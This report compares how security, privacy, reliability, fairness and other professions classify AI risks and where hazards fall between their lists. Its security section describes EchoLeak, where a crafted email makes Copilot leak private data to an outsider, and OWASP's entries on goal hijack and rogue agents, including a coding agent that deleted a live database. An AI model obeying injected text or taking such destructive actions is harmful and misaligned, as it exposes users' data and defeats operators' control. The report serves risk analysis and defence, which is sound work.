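# Gaps between the AI risk taxonomies of different fields

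## How can a risk fall between two taxonomies?

A risk taxonomy is a list of risk categories with rules for placing a case in one of them. Companies, auditors and regulators use these taxonomies to decide what to test an artificial intelligence (AI) system for, what to report and whom to put in charge. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, and found that writers on AI risk use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

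Much of this variety comes from the professions that write the lists, and six of them matter most for AI. Security specialists protect systems from technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Privacy specialists defend a person's right to control how others access or process data about them, as the same glossary describes it. Reliability specialists check that a system consistently does its intended job under the conditions its designers planned for. Fairness specialists look for systematic differences in how people fare, especially the worse outcomes for protected groups that *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) lists as disparate impact. Catastrophic-risk specialists study harm on the largest scale. An early version of New York's AI safety act set the threshold at death or serious injury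 to 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Enterprise-risk specialists work for one organisation and watch for anything that could keep it from meeting its objectives, such as a lawsuit or a failed product.

Each profession writes its list of risks for its own work. A hazard may fail to meet any list's criteria, or it may meet them in a way that leaves nobody dealing with it.

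### Hazard, harm, risk and incident

The basic terms come from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that write technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and its severity.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example from AI in which the hazard is a language model producing text whose bias hurts some groups more than others. An assessor rates the hazard's severity as "critical", since the discrimination could injure several people, and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. Those two ratings make up the risk. Two firms can therefore share a hazard but face quite different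 risks if one uses the model to write birthday cards and the other uses it to sort job applications.

The ISO/IEC definition of harm is rather narrow for AI. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the intergovernmental body OECD, adds violations of human, labour and intellectual property rights and disruption of critical infrastructure, and treats financial loss as harm to property. In the broad sense, which is the useful one here, harm is damage that people, organisations, society or the environment actually suffer, and a hazard is any condition or behaviour that could lead to it.

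An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or played a part in it. Sources differ on how to classify a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported events, counts "near harm" as an incident. Suppose an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps using tools and accounts, almost wires a pension to a stranger. This event would be a hazard under Perset and Aranda's definition but an incident under the database's.

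Professions define "risk" differently. The blog post *Risk, Hazard and Harm* lists the safety engineer's definition and a second one that suits enterprise risk: the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The second definition doesn't mention injury, so an enterprise-risk manager may have no risk to assess when a product hurts only outsiders and the company's objectives stay intact, even though a safety engineer would. Khlaaf complains that writers on AI also use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although "threat" comes from security and means an event that could affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

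### What gets on to a list

Every taxonomy sorts one kind of thing, its unit of classification, and has an entry condition that a case must meet to be included. Road safety shows how much both matter.

If someone slips on an icy pavement and breaks a hip, road safety statistics don't count the injury, because they sort only crashes. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, explains that under a definition from 1926, a pedestrian's fall is a road crash only if a moving vehicle plays a part. Police reports and insurance claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia also leave out such falls.

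Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing pedestrian and cyclist injuries from falls and collisions in British Columbia*, used hospital records to find out how many injuries are missed when only those involving a vehicle are counted. Between 2015 and 2019, the province's hospitals admitted 6,807 pedestrians with injuries from public roads. Falls accounted for 4,685 of them (68.8%), and collisions with motor vehicles for 2,036. The falls were missing from the two usual sources. They were also hard to find in the hospital records, which are organized by injury and use one code for a fall and another for a street or highway. The researchers had to combine the two codes to identify falls on roads.

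The vehicle condition is a reasonable rule for preventing traffic deaths, but a poor one for deciding where to repair pavements. Collisions cause the great majority of pedestrian deaths, and they were more often severe than falls (39.7% of the admissions, against 25.0% for falls).

The criteria for including a hazard can be much less settled on AI lists. One known hazard is goal misspecification, where designers give a system an objective that differs from what they wanted. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that advanced AI is safe, asks whether misspecification is a hazard in every system where it occurs or only in one that is also superintelligent and scheming. An analyst who takes the second view will leave most misspecified systems off the list.

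### Four ways to lose a hazard

A hazard can be overlooked in four ways: no list names it, it lands in a catch-all category, several lists each cover only part of it, or a list names it but nobody is responsible for it. This division is original to this report and does not come from a published standard. For each way, the table gives an invented AI hazard and shows how three greatly simplified lists would treat it. A dash means the hazard does not meet that list's condition for entry.

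| Hazard | Security list (needs an attacker) | Privacy list (needs personal data) | Enterprise list (needs a loss to the firm) | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shops' pricing agents drift to higher prices, though nobody told them to | – | – | – | No list names it |
| An agent deletes a firm's design files while tidying a disk | – | – | Other operational failure | Catch-all |
| An outsider reconstructs patients' records from a model's answers | Attack on a model | Disclosure of personal data | Fine and damaged reputation | Fragments |
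| A chatbot repeats a stranger's phone number from its training data | – | Disclosure of personal data | – | Named, but nobody is responsible |

Let *H* be the set of hazards and *C*ᵢ the categories of taxonomy *i*. The taxonomy is then a partial function *f*ᵢ : *H* ⇀ *C*ᵢ, meaning that *f*ᵢ may be undefined for some hazards. The taxonomy's entry condition determines which ones. A hazard *h* is a gap in the strict sense if *f*₁(*h*), …, *f*ₙ(*h*) are all undefined. Only the first row of the table is a gap in this sense.

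Insurance offers an everyday example of a strict gap. A homeowner with both flood and homeowner's policies can have no cover when water fills one small yard and its basement but stops at the fence. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, defines a flood as water over at least two acres of normally dry land or at least two properties, so the flood policy does not apply. PropertyCasualty360's *The Parameters of Flood Insurance* (2013) points out that the homeowner's policy excludes water too.

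Whether a strict gap exists depends on which lists one counts. Perset and Aranda's definition of an AI incident explicitly includes interactions between two or more AI systems, so a fourth list built on it would cover the pricing agents. To show that nobody names a hazard, a researcher has to check every relevant list, because a single list that names it refutes the claim.

In the second row, *f*₃(*h*) is "other", but so is the value for a power cut or a lost laptop, so the category doesn't distinguish between them. Adding an "other" category with no entry condition would close every strict gap, since the function would then have a value everywhere, but it would add no information about the risks. Catch-all categories also grow as a taxonomy ages. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put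 most incidents under "other". A category with a more specific name can hide as many differences as "other" does. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* warns against grouping distinct kinds of bias under "fairness", because each needs its own audit.

The third row has the opposite problem, because all three functions have values. Engineers call the attack model inversion. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) uses it to show how a purely technical analysis can miss the link between the attack, the privacy breach and the company's resulting fines and lost reputation. The security team can fix the vulnerability, the privacy team can inform the patients and the finance team can record the fine, but nobody may ask whether the company should have trained the model on patients' records.

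Researchers rarely connect such fragments in their papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics, where most fairness research appears, and AI safety, which covers catastrophic risk and technical robustness. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and checked 272 of the results by hand. They found that 95.4% of the papers did neither to any real degree. Only 59 properly bridged the fields, and none of those dealt with robustness against attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. These figures describe publishing habits, and a paper can be excellent while keeping to its own field. The two fields also share some problems, such as opaque models and weak governance. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that issues at the intersection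 can be missed when each field merely tolerates the other, which seems plausible for hazards like the one in the third row.

The functions *f*ᵢ cannot reveal the gap in the fourth row, so the notation needs another function, *m*, which maps each hazard to the person or team who must deal with it. The privacy list has a category for the leaked phone number, so *f*₂(*h*) has a value. But *m*(*h*) has none, because the model's supplier and the company that runs the chatbot each leave the matter to the other.

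This notation is simplified because it gives each hazard at most one category per list. Real categories overlap and, as Sidhu and colleagues note, reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. This makes the boundaries between rows less clear, but it does not affect the distinction between a hazard having a category and having someone in charge of it.

### Naming a risk and managing it

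To manage a risk, somebody has to estimate it for a particular system, choose a measure against it and answer for the result. Organisations record this in a risk register, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as listing risks with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. A taxonomy can name the risks without giving any of this other information. Khlaaf similarly objects that works that try to collect every possible hazard of machine learning do not show how a harm applies to a given system, how likely it is or how to find it.

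Measures for reducing AI risks are often catalogued separately from the risks themselves. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks and found that these frameworks also had inconsistent terms and gaps in coverage. A hazard may therefore have a category in a risk catalogue but no matching measure in a catalogue of mitigations.

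In law and policy too, a risk can have a category and still get little attention. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used a language model to match over 950 governance documents to categories of risk, and found that multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, were among the least covered. This evidence is suggestive at best. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, which presents the results, cautions that thin coverage may reflect how new the whole subject is. It also withdraws a headline finding, that "governance failure" is among the best covered risks, because the model did not apply the term accurately enough.

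Responsibility is hardest to assign when several companies share a system. Signs of trouble may appear at a cloud provider, a partner company or a developer who built on someone else's model, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single party sees them all. They cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Such a report helps only if it reaches someone with the duty and the power to act on it.

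According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI-specific governance roles grew by 17% in 2025, and the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. IAPP's *A view from DC*, quoting the same index, reports that firms have moved ownership of AI governance from their data and analytics departments to dedicated staff. These changes make it more likely that someone is responsible for a given hazard, although a job title alone does not establish which hazards its holder is responsible for.

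A category missing from one taxonomy does not prove that the risk is neglected. ISO/IEC explain "safe" as protected from recognised hazards, so there is reason to suspect that an unlisted hazard is being neglected, but another profession may recognise it. British Columbia's crash reports, for example, leave out falls on the pavement, which public health workers treat as a matter of injury prevention. However, those workers often do not distinguish a fall on a road from a fall at home, so the toll of the road network looks smaller than it is. A general precaution can also cover a hazard that no one thought to name. A firm that backs up its design files every night can restore them after a theft, a disk failure or deletion by an AI agent tidying up, even if none of the firm's lists mentions agents.

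## What do security, privacy and reliability specialists count as a risk?

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model emails a customer's file to the wrong person. A security specialist asks whether somebody tricked the assistant into sending it. A privacy specialist asks whom the file describes and what those people had agreed to. A reliability engineer asks whether the assistant did what its designers intended. Each specialist uses the answer to decide whether to list the event as a risk, and each leaves out some cases that the other two would include.

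### Security: attacks on a system

Security specialists traditionally sort threats by the system property each one damages. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read information. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the data or the system's behaviour, and availability means authorised users can reach the system when they need it. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of AI security on these properties and adds accountability, because people who lend their permissions to an AI agent still need to be able to audit and control what it does.

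A security team turns these properties into a list of risks by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what access they have and how much they know. The team therefore classifies risks by attack, or by step in an attack, and counts something as a risk only if it involves an attacker.

The US standards institute NIST applies this condition strictly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They define two of the goals, availability breakdown and integrity violation, as "deliberate interference" with a system. The third, privacy compromise, is the leakage of restricted information. For generative AI they add a fourth, misuse, where someone gets round the developer's restrictions. They acknowledge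 that design flaws can cause failures, such as inaccurate output, without any adversary, but put these flaws out of scope. They also leave ordinary cyberattacks on the computers that run an AI system to older taxonomies.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways people attack AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) compares it to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional computer systems. Both are matrices of tactics (an attacker's aims at one stage of an operation) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). Chang and colleagues, whose own framework competes with ATLAS, point out that it relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. This is in effect a second condition for entry, since an attack may not be listed until someone has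 tried or demonstrated it.

OWASP, an open-source security community, publishes shorter lists for developers. The current list for applications built on language models came out in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) says its research is based on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the text that a model reads. Excessive agency, which was sixth on the 2025 list, means giving a model more power to act than its job requires.

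The OWASP list counts different kinds of things as risks. Prompt injection is an attack, improper output handling is a weakness in the surrounding software, and misinformation is an outcome. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, when a user trusts a model's false output.

EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated in June 2025, shows how a case gets on to these lists. A crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, send private data to an outsider. The victim didn't have to click on anything in the email, only to use Copilot for some ordinary task that made it retrieve the message. NIST's scheme would classify the attack as follows:

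1. The system is generative AI.
2. The attack happens after deployment, and the attacker never touches the training data.
3. The goal is a privacy compromise.
4. The attacker's capability is control over a text that the model will read, which makes this an indirect prompt injection.
5. The attacker does not need to know the model's parameters, so the attack can be black-box.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), OWASP's separate list for AI agents, gives EchoLeak as the example for its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, even though nobody has documented a victim of the attack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents, therefore records EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability and not as realised harm.

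The same private messages could also leak without an attacker, if Copilot misreads a request and attaches them to a reply. Confidentiality suffers just as much, but NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover this leak. The last three steps can't be applied because there are no attacker goals, capabilities or knowledge to classify.

Security as a whole also covers risks that don't involve an attacker. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) lists accidents, equipment failures and natural disasters as sources of threat alongside adversaries. So a company's general security team may well handle an accidental leak, even if the AI attack taxonomy it uses would exclude it.

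### Agentic entries that need no attacker

OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025, and several of its ten entries relax the condition, though the number depends on whose wording one uses. Kumar and colleagues set out the minimum evidence they require to assign an event to an entry. Sotiropoulos's slides, *Agentic Security* (2026), explain the entries based on a release candidate of the list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes each entry in one line. The table compares the three wordings.

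| Entry | Is an attacker necessary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Yes | Kumar and colleagues require instructions or content from an attacker |
| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Depends on the wording | Kumar and colleagues accept any unsafe use of a permitted tool; Sotiropoulos describes attackers influencing the choice of tool |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | Depends on the wording | TechRepublic includes agents that leak credentials unintentionally; in the example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker then exploits the leak |
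| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Yes | Someone has to supply or tamper with a component |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | Depends on the wording | Kumar and colleagues accept any code that runs where it should not; Sotiropoulos specifies crafted prompts or poisoned inputs |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | Depends on the wording | Kumar and colleagues require only corrupted context; Sotiropoulos describes adversaries planting it |
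| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Yes | Someone has to forge, alter or replay a message |
| 8. Cascading Failures | No | A single fault can spread from agent to agent |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Depends on the wording | Sotiropoulos describes attackers exploiting trust; Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention only persuasive explanations that mislead operators |
| 10. Rogue Agents | No | An agent's behaviour can drift without outside interference |

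The eighth and tenth entries are the two clear cases. For cascading failures, Sotiropoulos gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. The mistake may come from a false alert that somebody injected or from a hallucination. Other defence agents accept the alarm and start shutting down parts of the network, so the organisation causes its own outage.

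Sotiropoulos and colleagues' entry on rogue agents describes "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and cites a coding agent on the platform Replit that deleted a live database. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises the entry as "rogue agent misalignment". Misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its designers or users wanted, used to be a topic for AI safety researchers rather than security teams.

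Other security bodies are moving the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) counts accidental harm from misaligned agents as part of agentic security, along with attacks. When Kumar and colleagues matched their catalogue to the OWASP list, all 451 records within its scope fitted at least one entry. This evidence is weakened by the fact that 175 of those records matched only through rules the team had written, but it still suggests that security lists no longer exclude risks that have no attacker, at least for agents.

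### Privacy: information about people

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the legal scholar Daniel Solove gave up on finding one definition of privacy and sorted the activities that cause privacy problems instead. There are sixteen, in four groups:

- Collection of information covers surveillance and interrogation.
- Processing covers aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use and exclusion.
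- Dissemination covers breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation and distortion.
- Invasion covers intrusion and interference with a person's decisions.

On Solove's list, aggregation means combining scattered facts about someone, secondary use means using data for a purpose the person did not agree to, and exclusion means keeping people from knowing about or influencing what happens to their data. Only insecurity deals with poor protection against leaks and improper access, so a company with excellent security could still cause most of the problems on the list.

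Engineers use LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, to check a design for privacy threats. They start with a diagram of how data moves between people, processes and data stores, then check each flow for seven kinds of threat, whose initials form the name: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. Each item LINDDUN classifies is a threat at a particular point in a data flow.

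Security and privacy specialists can disagree about non-repudiation, which means that people cannot plausibly deny having done something. Security engineers usually want it because it stops a customer from disowning a payment. But it is dangerous for a whistleblower or a voter, and LINDDUN lists it as a privacy threat. An audit log that meets the accountability requirement in Chang and colleagues' definition of AI security could therefore create a threat on LINDDUN's list.

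In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared 321 reported AI privacy incidents with Solove's list of privacy problems. For each incident, they asked whether AI had created a new risk, made an old one worse or changed nothing important. They ended up with twelve categories. Eleven come from Solove, and the twelfth, which they call phrenology/physiognomy, covers systems that infer someone's character, emotions or social traits from physical appearance. They are stricter than Solove and include a risk only if it has appeared in a reported incident and AI created it or made it worse. This excludes five of Solove's problems, including blackmail.

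### When a lawful inference causes harm

Privacy differs most clearly from security in that a privacy harm does not require a breach. For example, in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel trained a model on the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay and one straight man at random, the model correctly identified which was gay 88% of the time. It did not depend on obvious clues, since fewer than 5% of the users the researchers labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay groups.

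Suppose an advertiser runs a similar model on Likes that people have made public, in a country where this is legal. A security analyst would find nothing wrong. The advertiser had permission to read the data, changed nothing and left the site running normally. For a privacy analyst, the classification goes like this:

1. The data relate to identifiable people, so the case meets the entry condition.
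2. Under Solove's taxonomy, combining hundreds of trivial Likes into a revealing profile is aggregation. Using them for advertising is secondary use if people shared them only to chat with friends, and keeping the prediction from them is exclusion.
3. A LINDDUN diagram would show Likes flowing into the model and a score flowing out to the advertising system. The first flow involves linking. The score raises unawareness and unintervenability, because people cannot see or correct it.
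4. Under Lee and colleagues' taxonomy, AI makes the aggregation worse by finding patterns that a human reader would miss. If the advertiser used photographs instead of Likes, the case would fall under phrenology/physiognomy.

Access controls cannot prevent this harm because they protect existing records, and the model creates the sensitive record from data that nobody thought worth protecting.

Opinions differ on whether an inference harms anyone if nobody acts on it. Solove thinks that aggregation can injure people's dignity by upsetting their expectations about how much others know. US courts have been less willing to recognize such harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau's name-matching software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, because the bureau had sent their reports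 to other businesses. The misleading labels on the rest had stayed in internal files, and the majority saw no concrete harm in that. A privacy taxonomy could include all 8,185 cases, but one that used the Court's test for harm would include only 1,853.

The law also restricts some inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, get the same special protection as an explicit statement of it. The advertiser's model would be much harder to justify in Europe, so an analyst there might add LINDDUN's last category, non-compliance.

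The condition about personal data excludes harms that do not depend on information about specific people. An insurer could use anonymous statistics to raise prices for a whole neighbourhood without processing data about any individual resident. Anonymising data can therefore stop a hazard from counting as a privacy risk while leaving much of the harm in place.

The word "privacy" doesn't reliably mark this boundary in AI security. Vassilev and colleagues explain that their field uses "privacy" where traditional security taxonomies use "confidentiality", so they count the theft of a model's weights as a privacy compromise. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and stealing them may harm the developer without exposing anyone's personal data. AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, groups these problems differently. In its matrix, which Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce,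 model inversion appears under security and anonymisation under performance.

### Reliability: departures from what a system should do

Reliability engineers take their basic vocabulary from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. The three form a chain:

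fault → error → failure → fault in the next system → …

For example, a programmer might write a line of code that converts miles to kilometres incorrectly. This fault lies dormant until the line runs and produces an error, a wrong distance in the computer's memory. If a navigation system displays that distance, its service has failed. If a delivery company's planning software then uses that distance, the failure becomes a fault in the company's system.

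The scheme of Avizienis and colleagues does not require an attacker. It classifies faults partly by whether people introduced them maliciously, so an honest mistake can start the chain that leads to a failure, as can a computer virus. A failure is a departure from correct service, so a problem counts as a reliability risk only if there is some account of what correct service is.

The most common tool for finding such risks in advance is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which grew out of American military procedures in the 1940s. An engineer lists each component, the ways it could fail, and the effects on the whole system. In the traditional version, each failure mode gets three scores from 1 to 10, for severity (*S*), frequency of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*). Their product is the risk priority number:

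RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

The formula can give very different failures the same RPN. A rare but deadly failure with scores of 10, 1 and 6 gets 60, and so does a nuisance with scores of 3, 5 and 4. Partly for this reason, the American and German car industries' joint handbook of 2019 replaced the RPN with a table of priorities that gives more weight to severity.

### Harm without a malfunction

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway drove under a lorry that was crossing the road, killing the car's driver. Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, was on but did not brake. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise traffic crossing the car's path.

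This makes the crash difficult to classify as a failure. There was no faulty component for an FMEA to find, because the camera, radar and software all did roughly what their designers had intended. But Avizienis and colleagues recognise that a service can also fail when its specification does not adequately describe what the system should do. On that reading, the fault lay in the specification, and an engineer who checks parts against the specification won't find it.

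The car industry has a standard for this kind of case. ISO 26262, its main standard for electronic safety, deals with hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, often shortened to SOTIF, and deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. Its unit of classification is a combination of two things. One is a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit on the system's performance, and the other is a triggering condition in the outside world that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The Florida crash goes through the standard as follows:

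1. No electronic part malfunctioned, so the case falls outside ISO 26262 and is a candidate for ISO 21448.
2. The functional insufficiency was the system's inability to recognise crossing traffic.
3. The triggering condition was a lorry turning across a highway where Autopilot was in use.
4. The hazardous behaviour was continuing at speed, and the harm was the driver's death.

ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers should test to find unknown hazardous scenarios, then make them safe by redesigning the system or restricting its use. The standard is one of the few with a separate category for hazards nobody has listed yet, although a developer can only estimate how many remain. It excludes attacks because the industry has a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

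### Systems without a precise specification

A driver-assistance system has a fairly clear purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot must answer almost any request, and no document states the correct response to each. If a chatbot summarises a contract and leaves out a clause, one reader may call that a failure and another may call it a reasonable choice about length. Without a specification, neither can prove they are right.

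FMEA has a related problem because it assumes that an engineer can divide a system into parts and say what each one is for. The weights of a language model do not come with separate functions, so the analyst tends to end up treating the whole model as one component whose failure mode is "wrong output". Occurrence is also hard to estimate, because an error rate measured on last year's questions may not hold when users ask about something else.

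Developers have tried to fill the gap by writing down how their models should behave. Chang and colleagues mention one example, OpenAI's Model Spec. Such a document helps because an answer that plainly contradicts it counts as a failure. But its principles are written in ordinary language and can conflict, so somebody still has to judge the borderline cases.

### Unsafe interactions between working parts

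Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a problem of control rather than of component failure. One of her standard examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the jolt of the legs unfolding made the sensors briefly signal contact, and the software took this for a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, and the software followed its requirements, but the combination caused the accident.

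Leveson's method for finding such combinations is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which she and John Thomas describe in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst first decides which losses are unacceptable and which hazards could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organisations as well as machines. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe for the controller to omit it, provide it when it shouldn't, get its timing or order wrong, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about.

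An analyst applying STPA to the Florida crash would identify "does not brake when a vehicle crosses the path" as an unsafe control action, whether or not the specification required braking. The analysis would also cover the human driver, whose job was to supervise. The investigators concluded that Autopilot's design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. An analyst who treats the driver and the software as two controllers of one car has a good chance of spotting that problem in advance, but would probably miss it by inspecting the software alone.

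STPA is the least restrictive of the reliability tools about what counts as a risk. It includes any hazard that could lead to a loss the analyst has chosen to prevent, such as a death, a leak or a ruined reputation, so its results depend heavily on the analyst's choices. STPA also gives no probabilities, so a manager who ranks risks by likelihood and severity has to get the likelihoods from somewhere else.

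Reliability methods mostly exclude harm from a system that works as intended. Making the advertiser's model more accurate, for example, would improve its reliability but worsen the intrusion on the people it profiles. STPA could include that harm, but only if someone had listed loss of privacy at the start of the analysis.

| | Security | Privacy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of classification | An attack or a step in one; OWASP also lists weaknesses and outcomes | A harmful activity (Solove), a threat in a data flow (LINDDUN) or a risk that AI changes (Lee and colleagues) | A fault, error or failure; a functional insufficiency with its trigger (ISO 21448); an unsafe control action (STPA) |
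| Entry condition | An attacker, though some agentic entries no longer need one | Information about an identifiable person, or an intrusion on someone | A departure from correct service; for STPA, a possible loss that the analyst has named |
| Main lists and methods | MITRE ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2, OWASP's lists for language models and agents | Solove's taxonomy, LINDDUN, Lee and colleagues' taxonomy | Avizienis and colleagues' taxonomy, FMEA, ISO 21448, STPA |
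| AI example | A crafted email makes Copilot leak private data | A model infers sexual orientation from public Likes | Driver-assistance software does not brake for a crossing lorry |
| What the condition shuts out | Accidental leaks and inaccurate output | Harm from anonymous data or from no personal data at all | Harm from a system that works as intended |

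## What do fairness, catastrophic-risk and enterprise-risk specialists count as a risk?

A hiring tool can reject good applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another, even if it works as specified, leaks no data and hasn't been attacked. Fairness specialists would list this as a harm. Catastrophic-risk specialists would probably leave it out unless it spread through the whole labour market, and an enterprise-risk manager would mainly consider how likely the applicants were to sue.

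### Fairness: harms to groups

Fairness specialists classify harms to people, and they traditionally distinguish allocation harms from representation harms. An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds something valuable, such as jobs, loans or medical care, from a group. A representation harm occurs when a system portrays a group as inferior or leaves it out, even if nobody loses money. In 2013, for example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up a larger share of adverts containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans.

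Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mainly from computing research, and arrived at a longer list with five types of harm:

- Representational harms include stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a social group.
- Allocative harms are lost opportunities and economic losses.
- Quality-of-service harms arise when a product works worse for some groups, who then feel excluded, put in extra effort or lose the benefit of using it.
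- Interpersonal harms include loss of control over one's life, harassment through technology, damage to health and violations of privacy.
- Societal harms include misinformation, the weakening of democracy, growing inequality and pollution.

The list can include any harm that people suffer as a result of a system's use in the world. Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms usually also require that one group fare worse than another.

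The interpersonal and societal types also look somewhat like catch-all categories. Shelby and colleagues tagged each distinct kind of harm they found, then merged the tags. About 35 tags went into the representational, allocative and quality-of-service types, and 134 went into the other two. The counts depend on how finely the team split the harms, but they suggest that an engineer would learn much less about what went wrong from the label "societal harm" than from "allocative harm".

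A single product can cause several types of harm. Shelby and colleagues cite a study in which speech recognition software made about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. People who change how they talk so that the software understands them suffer a quality-of-service harm. If an employer uses the same software to score video interviews, some of them may also miss out on a job, which is an allocative harm.

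### Measuring the gap between groups

An auditor tests a system for allocative harm by comparing its errors across groups. Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,200 people, half of whom are qualified.

| Group | Qualified applicants | Qualified but rejected | Unqualified applicants | Unqualified but accepted | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Black | 100 | 25 | 100 | 10 | 85 of 200 |

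The tool makes 135 mistakes in 1,200 decisions, so it is right about 89% of the time. That average hides a large difference in the false rejection rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the tool turns down:

- White applicants: 50 / 500 = 10%
- Black applicants: 25 / 100 = 25%

Whether this difference counts as a risk depends on the test. Under a rule of thumb used since 1978, American regulators compare the groups' acceptance rates and generally take a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Here the rates are 42.5% and 50%, a ratio of 0.85, so the tool passes. An auditor who compared false rejection rates would report that qualified Black applicants were two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

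Both tests also miss some harms because they measure only differences between groups. If the employer changed the tool so that it rejected 125 qualified white applicants instead of 50, both groups would have a false rejection rate of 25% and an acceptance rate of 42.5%. Both gaps would disappear, but no Black applicants would be helped, and the number of qualified people rejected would double from 75 to 150. A reliability engineer would object to the new version, but someone checking only for unequal treatment would have no reason to.

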